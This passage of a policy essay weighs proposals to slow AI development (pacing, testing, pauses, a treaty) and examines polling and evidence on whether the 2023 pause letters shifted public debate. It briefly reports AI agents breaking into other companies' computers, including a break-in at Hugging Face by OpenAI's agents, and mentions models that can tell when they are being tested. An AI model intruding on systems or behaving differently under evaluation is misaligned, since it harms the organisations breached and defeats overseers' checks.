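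Karpf objected mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thought that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the company matched those salaries, they would depend on it. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts the auditing firm approved.

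An outside assessment that METR published in November gives some support to both sides. It examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust. A government inspector might also have to keep such evidence secret, but would not need the company's permission to see it or act on it.

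Amodei and Karpf agree that voluntary promises are not enough, since Amodei had asked governments to require the same access at other companies and had proposed a law in November. They disagree more about who should write the rules. Karpf thought it was a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, and wanted regulators to use their existing powers more.

David Sacks also accused Anthropic of serving itself, but he drew the opposite conclusion about regulation. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", repeating his charge of a year earlier. A general slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a competitor still catching up would not have to wait. A similar law would burden the leaders most. Whether it helped them would depend on details such as how much it cost smaller companies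 to comply with the testing rules.

### The time available before China catches up

Amodei shared some of the White House's fears about China. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted to keep the export controls on chips. He also thought coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead.

The time gained depends on the size of that lead, which MIRI's researchers had put at about six months. Slowing down gains no more time than stopping. If American companies work at half speed, they lose their lead over China in a year, but they make six months' worth of progress in that year, so they gain only six months.

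Anthropic's six-week delay fits easily within such a lead, but Amodei's extra year or two does not, unless China also slows down or export controls hold it back. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could slow down more than MIRI's estimate suggests without falling behind, which partly undermines his objection. Someone who expects a Chinese company to catch up within weeks has a much better reason to oppose one country slowing down alone.

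### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit their output. A court could view an agreement to delay new AI models in much the same way, even if the companies made it for safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as one that each laboratory could adopt on its own, and Anthropic did not need a competitor's consent for its 14-day wait. But a company that acts alone can't be sure that others will follow, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve. A law requiring every company to wait would deal with both problems, because no company would need an agreement with a rival.

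### The complaint that pacing is too weak

People who want a ban worry instead that pacing would change too little. In 2023, Connor Leahy complained that responsible scaling policies let companies keep building stronger models, and that complaint applies equally to voluntary pacing. Anthropic adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommended, and OpenAI's first limit has no number.

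Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility is a claim about politics, and a higher risk estimate doesn't refute it. For example, if a treaty would remove half the risk but has a 5% chance of taking effect, and a pacing law would remove 5% of the risk and has a 60% chance of passing, the treaty removes 2.5% of the risk on average and the law removes 3%, however large that risk is.

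Campaigners can reply that the 5% is not fixed either. Few people thought in 2022 that a US senator would propose a ban on superintelligence, and a treaty may become more likely if more people ask for one. Campaigners can also ask for a pacing law as a first step, unless they believe it would satisfy lawmakers and end the discussion. The second part of Amodei's answer, that a pause is undesirable, depends on his belief that developers can make AI safe while continuing to build it, which MIRI's researchers reject.

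### What each option requires people to believe

The case for each of the five main options now under discussion depends on different beliefs. The table is based on the assumption that people judge each option mainly by its effect on catastrophic risk, although more ordinary harms could also justify the first two.

| Option | Size of the risk | Whether the measure works | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
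| Transparency rules, such as SB 53 | Large enough to be worth monitoring | Companies report honestly, and someone acts on what they report | Very little |
| Mandatory testing before release | A real chance of serious harm | Tests reveal dangerous abilities, even in models that can tell they are being tested | Untested foreign models do not cancel out the benefit |
| Pacing | High enough to justify delaying AI's benefits | Regulators can measure progress, and researchers use the extra time well | The leading country can afford to slow down, or its rivals slow down too |
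| Conditional pause | High once the trigger occurs | The trigger comes before the catastrophe, and someone can make companies stop | Other leading developers also stop, and each side can check |
| Ban by treaty | High even if developers are careful | Inspectors can find secret projects, and the ban doesn't create worse dangers | The United States and China both join and keep their promises |

Disagreement about the size of the risk still matters a great deal for some of these choices. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might accept transparency rules but would support pacing only if its downsides were very small. Trump rejects the warnings themselves, so better evidence about the danger could in principle change his position.

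Among people with high-end risk estimates, support for a treaty often depends less on the estimate than on how long they expect safety research to take and whether they think a halt is feasible. Amodei and MIRI's researchers both take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Amodei thinks developers can make AI safe with a little more time, and he doubts that a halt is feasible. MIRI's researchers think that safety may take decades and that inspectors could enforce a halt in the meantime. If Amodei's estimate rose from 25% to 50% and he kept his other beliefs, he could still reject a treaty. Evidence that safety research was failing, or that China would accept inspections, would give him a better reason to support one.

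Amodei and Altman both want a slower pace, but their plans could stop different models because the plans rely on different measures. Karpf and Amodei could support the same testing law and still disagree about whether Anthropic should help write it. Sacks and Karpf are both suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but only Karpf wants stronger regulation. Agreeing on p(doom) would not end any of these disputes.

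## How much of the change the letters caused

Five years ago, hardly anyone in public life was discussing a slowdown in AI development, let alone a treaty to ban superintelligence. The letters and proposals of 2023 called for such measures early and loudly, which is a reason to give them credit for the change. Giving them credit means claiming that, without them, these measures would have entered public debate later or not at all. It is much easier to defend the claim that the measures would have entered later. Either claim could be true even if the letters didn't raise anyone's p(doom), because a new policy option can make an existing risk estimate relevant.

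Three things other than the letters could explain the change. First, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and millions of people could see for themselves what the models did. Second, the models improved quickly in 2026, and some of them broke into other companies' computers. Third, the heads of AI companies might have warned the public even if nobody had asked them to sign anything.

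| Main cause | What we should then expect to find |
|---|---|
| The letters and proposals | Pause proposals spread from spring 2023, and officials cite the texts |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Concern rises from late 2022, especially among people who use the models |
| Events of 2026 | Little changes until 2026, when politicians start citing particular incidents |
| Company leaders | Executives call for limits before the letters or independently of them, and officials cite the executives |

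These causes can also work together. Journalists might have ignored a letter about stopping at GPT-4 if GPT-4 had not just impressed them.

### Eleven crowded weeks

The explanations are hard to tell apart by timing. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hinton's departure from Google, OpenAI's proposal for an agency and the extinction statement all came within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023. If public concern rose that spring, any of these events, or the release itself, could be the reason. Google searches about existential risk from AI rose and then fell back, so at least some of the attention was brief.

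Counting how often "extinction" and "pause" appear in newspapers and parliamentary records could help measure the letters' effect, provided the two words were counted separately. People have worried about machines that kill people for a century, and ChatGPT could have revived that fear without the letters. A six-month pause in training is a much more specific idea, so mentions of it are probably better evidence of the letters' influence. The counts would have to start before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and leave out news stories about the pause letter itself, which show that it got publicity but not that anyone took up its proposal.

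The evidence about officials is more direct. Sunak, Schumer and Sanders each cited the pause letter or the extinction statement, so they clearly knew about them. But Sanders was also worried about electricity bills and jobs, and might have opposed data centers anyway.

There is also some evidence that the models themselves had an effect. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Trying the models may have made people worry. But adults under 30 were also twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older, so age could explain part of the gap if younger adults used AI more.

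### Polls after the pause letter

On April 3, 2023, within a week of the letter's publication, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent said they would, 13% said they would oppose it, and the rest were unsure. At the start of the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

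An introduction like that could push people toward saying yes, so YouGov tested three versions on April 7–11, randomly assigning each of 1,000 adult citizens to one of them.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The pause alone, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The original wording, citing the letter | 61% | 19% |
| The original wording plus critics' arguments | 60% | 20% |

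With only about 330 people answering each version, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. If the signatories' authority had persuaded the public, mentioning them should have made more difference. The letter's clearest effect here was to get pollsters to ask about a pause, which most people seem to have been willing to support as soon as somebody suggested it.

That reading is limited because some people who saw the plain version had presumably already heard of the letter, and all three groups had just answered questions about what might wipe out humanity. Only a poll taken before the letter came out could show whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

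Support was lower when the question was tougher or gave both sides. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) describes an April 14 poll of 2,444 adults, in which 51% supported a temporary pause on AI research after reading messages for and against it. In another 2023 poll, listed by AI Impacts, 49% supported and 25% opposed a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". That poll came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, so a sympathetic sponsor evidently did not guarantee high support.

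The same polls show how much concern depends on being asked. In April, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Only 43% had said the same about extinction from any cause, a kind of inconsistency also found in the surveys of AI researchers. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. On June 2 and 3, just after the extinction statement, Elsey and Moss ran another poll for Rethink Priorities and estimated that most American adults did not actively worry about AI's negative effects.

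### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)). The question's wording may have raised that figure, because the alternative was to develop AI quickly and accept mistakes along the way, which few people would choose for anything.

The Future of Life Institute released the main poll on superintelligence alongside its own call for a ban. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5. Participants first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

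According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop such AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The second group's position was close to the Statement's first condition.

Some other answers in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggest that these preferences were not firm. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Even more supported regulating it like software, which usually means lightly, so many people must have supported both. Two-thirds also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway.

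Polling by Bentley University and Gallup found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years after the 2023 letters, then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before (Semafor). If the letters had turned Americans against AI for good, opinion should have worsened steadily instead. Worry about AI, however, had been increasing since 2023, according to a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, though most people still reported little of it. Both findings can be true, since someone can find AI more useful each year and also worry more about where it is heading.

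Worry about jobs explains the reversal better than the year's most famous incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which didn't happen until July. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that by March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the same poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) reports a similar change among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in a year. None of the three rival explanations covers worry about jobs, which has little to do with extinction.

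The share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI also rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

By September, the warnings from Anthropic's staff and the calls for pacing were in the news. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% about right, and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

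It is less clear that the public wants a halt. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the bill. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Voters may like the bill's purpose without wanting everything in it. In May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while 49% preferred that it act alone (Fox News, 2026). A treaty would need the public to accept such coordination as well as fear superintelligence.

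### Support without priority

People can support a pause when a pollster suggests one and still vote entirely on the price of groceries. A politician deciding whether to take on the AI industry needs to know how many votes depend on it, and AI was a much weaker issue by that measure than by poll support for a pause.

In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). In spring 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, compared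 with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

The alarming news of late summer did not change the order of voters' priorities. In October, about eight in ten voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). The economy, healthcare and the war also led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On the eve of the election, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that living costs still ranked well ahead of AI, although 72% of people in a separate poll opposed an AI data center in their own community.

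Holly Elmore, who organizes the protest group PauseAI US, sees more progress. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she writes that Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion or guns. That may be true, but neither of those issues reached 4% in Pew's list either, so AI can outrank both and still decide few votes.

### What reading about extinction does to people

Critics in 2023 feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Their experiments are also a rare direct measure of how much such warnings change people's beliefs.

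The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

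*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which participants read headlines and then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a real but modest effect. A ten-point scale in the third experiment gave weaker evidence of an effect.

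Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

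This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals stop caring about bias or fraud. It is weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. They had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so even the control group had probably heard the warnings before. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

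Institutions have limited time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Two official efforts from late 2023 give mixed evidence. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the largest models, while three of the four roundtables on risk at Bletchley Park dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

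### What the people involved believe

A year after the pause letter, Aguirre, one of its organizers, wrote that it had "sparked a global debate", and cited the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act as signs of growing alarm. Axios had already credited the letter with helping to "normalize expressing deep AI fears". But not everything that followed the letter came from it, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

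Elmore's account is more useful because it describes the reactions she got at the time. When she began organizing in 2023, she raised the idea of a pause with AI safety experts in Berkeley because it had polled so well after the letter. They told her that a pause was "all but impossible", both technically and politically, and that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement. So the letter gave at least one campaigner a reason to start, while many specialists remained unconvinced.

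She also argues that people forget their views have changed and come to believe they always held the opinion that won. If she is right, we should be wary of anyone, on either side, who now remembers that a slowdown was bound to become respectable. Documents from the time are more reliable. Grace's December 2022 essay, written before the letter, describes the taboo and supports Elmore's memory of it.

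Skeptics within the AI safety community credit ChatGPT. They think officials changed their minds because they saw what the models could do, not because a few brave people spoke up. The two accounts may describe different steps, since seeing a demonstration can convince senators that AI is powerful without giving them the idea of a six-month pause or an agency with inspectors.

Other campaigners doubt that warnings of extinction work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This fits the 2026 polls, in which fears about jobs grew quickly. A movement built on those fears might win a slowdown without convincing anyone that p(doom)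 is high.

### Did the letters provoke a backlash?

The letters may also have made costly measures harder to pass. Reid Hoffman thought so in 2023. He told Axios that the people who wrote the pause letter were claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and said, "It hurts the cause." A demand for a halt might alert companies and investors to a threat of regulation they would otherwise have ignored, or associate fear of AI with one political camp.

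Leaders of the organized opposition to AI regulation have mostly attacked something more recent than the letters. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering after it supported a California law, and Trump's posts of September 2026 followed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Companies that stand to lose money from regulation would probably have fought it whoever proposed it first. Better evidence that the letters caused a backlash would be lawmakers who were open to safety rules before March 2023 and turned against them because of the pause demand.

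The parties do now differ. Ortutay and Sanders report that about three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Six in ten Democrats favor coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans would rather act alone. But the timing makes the letters an unlikely cause. In late 2024, more than a year and a half after the pause letter, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans (Rutgers University). The questions differ, but Democrats do not seem to have been the more suspicious party then. Trump's return to office and his alliance with the industry are a likelier explanation.

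Neither party has won the issue of AI. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew they agreed with neither party on it, a far larger share than for any of the other eleven subjects in the survey. If AI were one party's cause, the answers would have favored that party more.

### How much later?

A slowdown would probably have been under discussion by September 2026 even without the 2023 letters. Amodei, Sanders and Casar cited mainly recent events, not the letters, when they argued for their September plans.

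The letters could have brought the debate forward by up to about three and a half years, from September 2026 to March 2023, but probably by less. Grace was already arguing for a slowdown in 2022, and OpenAI had written about limiting the growth of computing power before the pause letter came out. Neither was asking governments to stop anything immediately, but either might have started a public debate within a year or two, particularly once GPT-4 was on sale.

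The earlier start mattered because researchers used the time to draft treaties, work out how inspectors might count chips, and discover problems such as the overhang after a long pause. When politicians became interested in 2026, they could choose among fairly detailed plans. That year's events, including a breach at Hugging Face, gave them a reason to act but could not have shown them how to write a compute cap.
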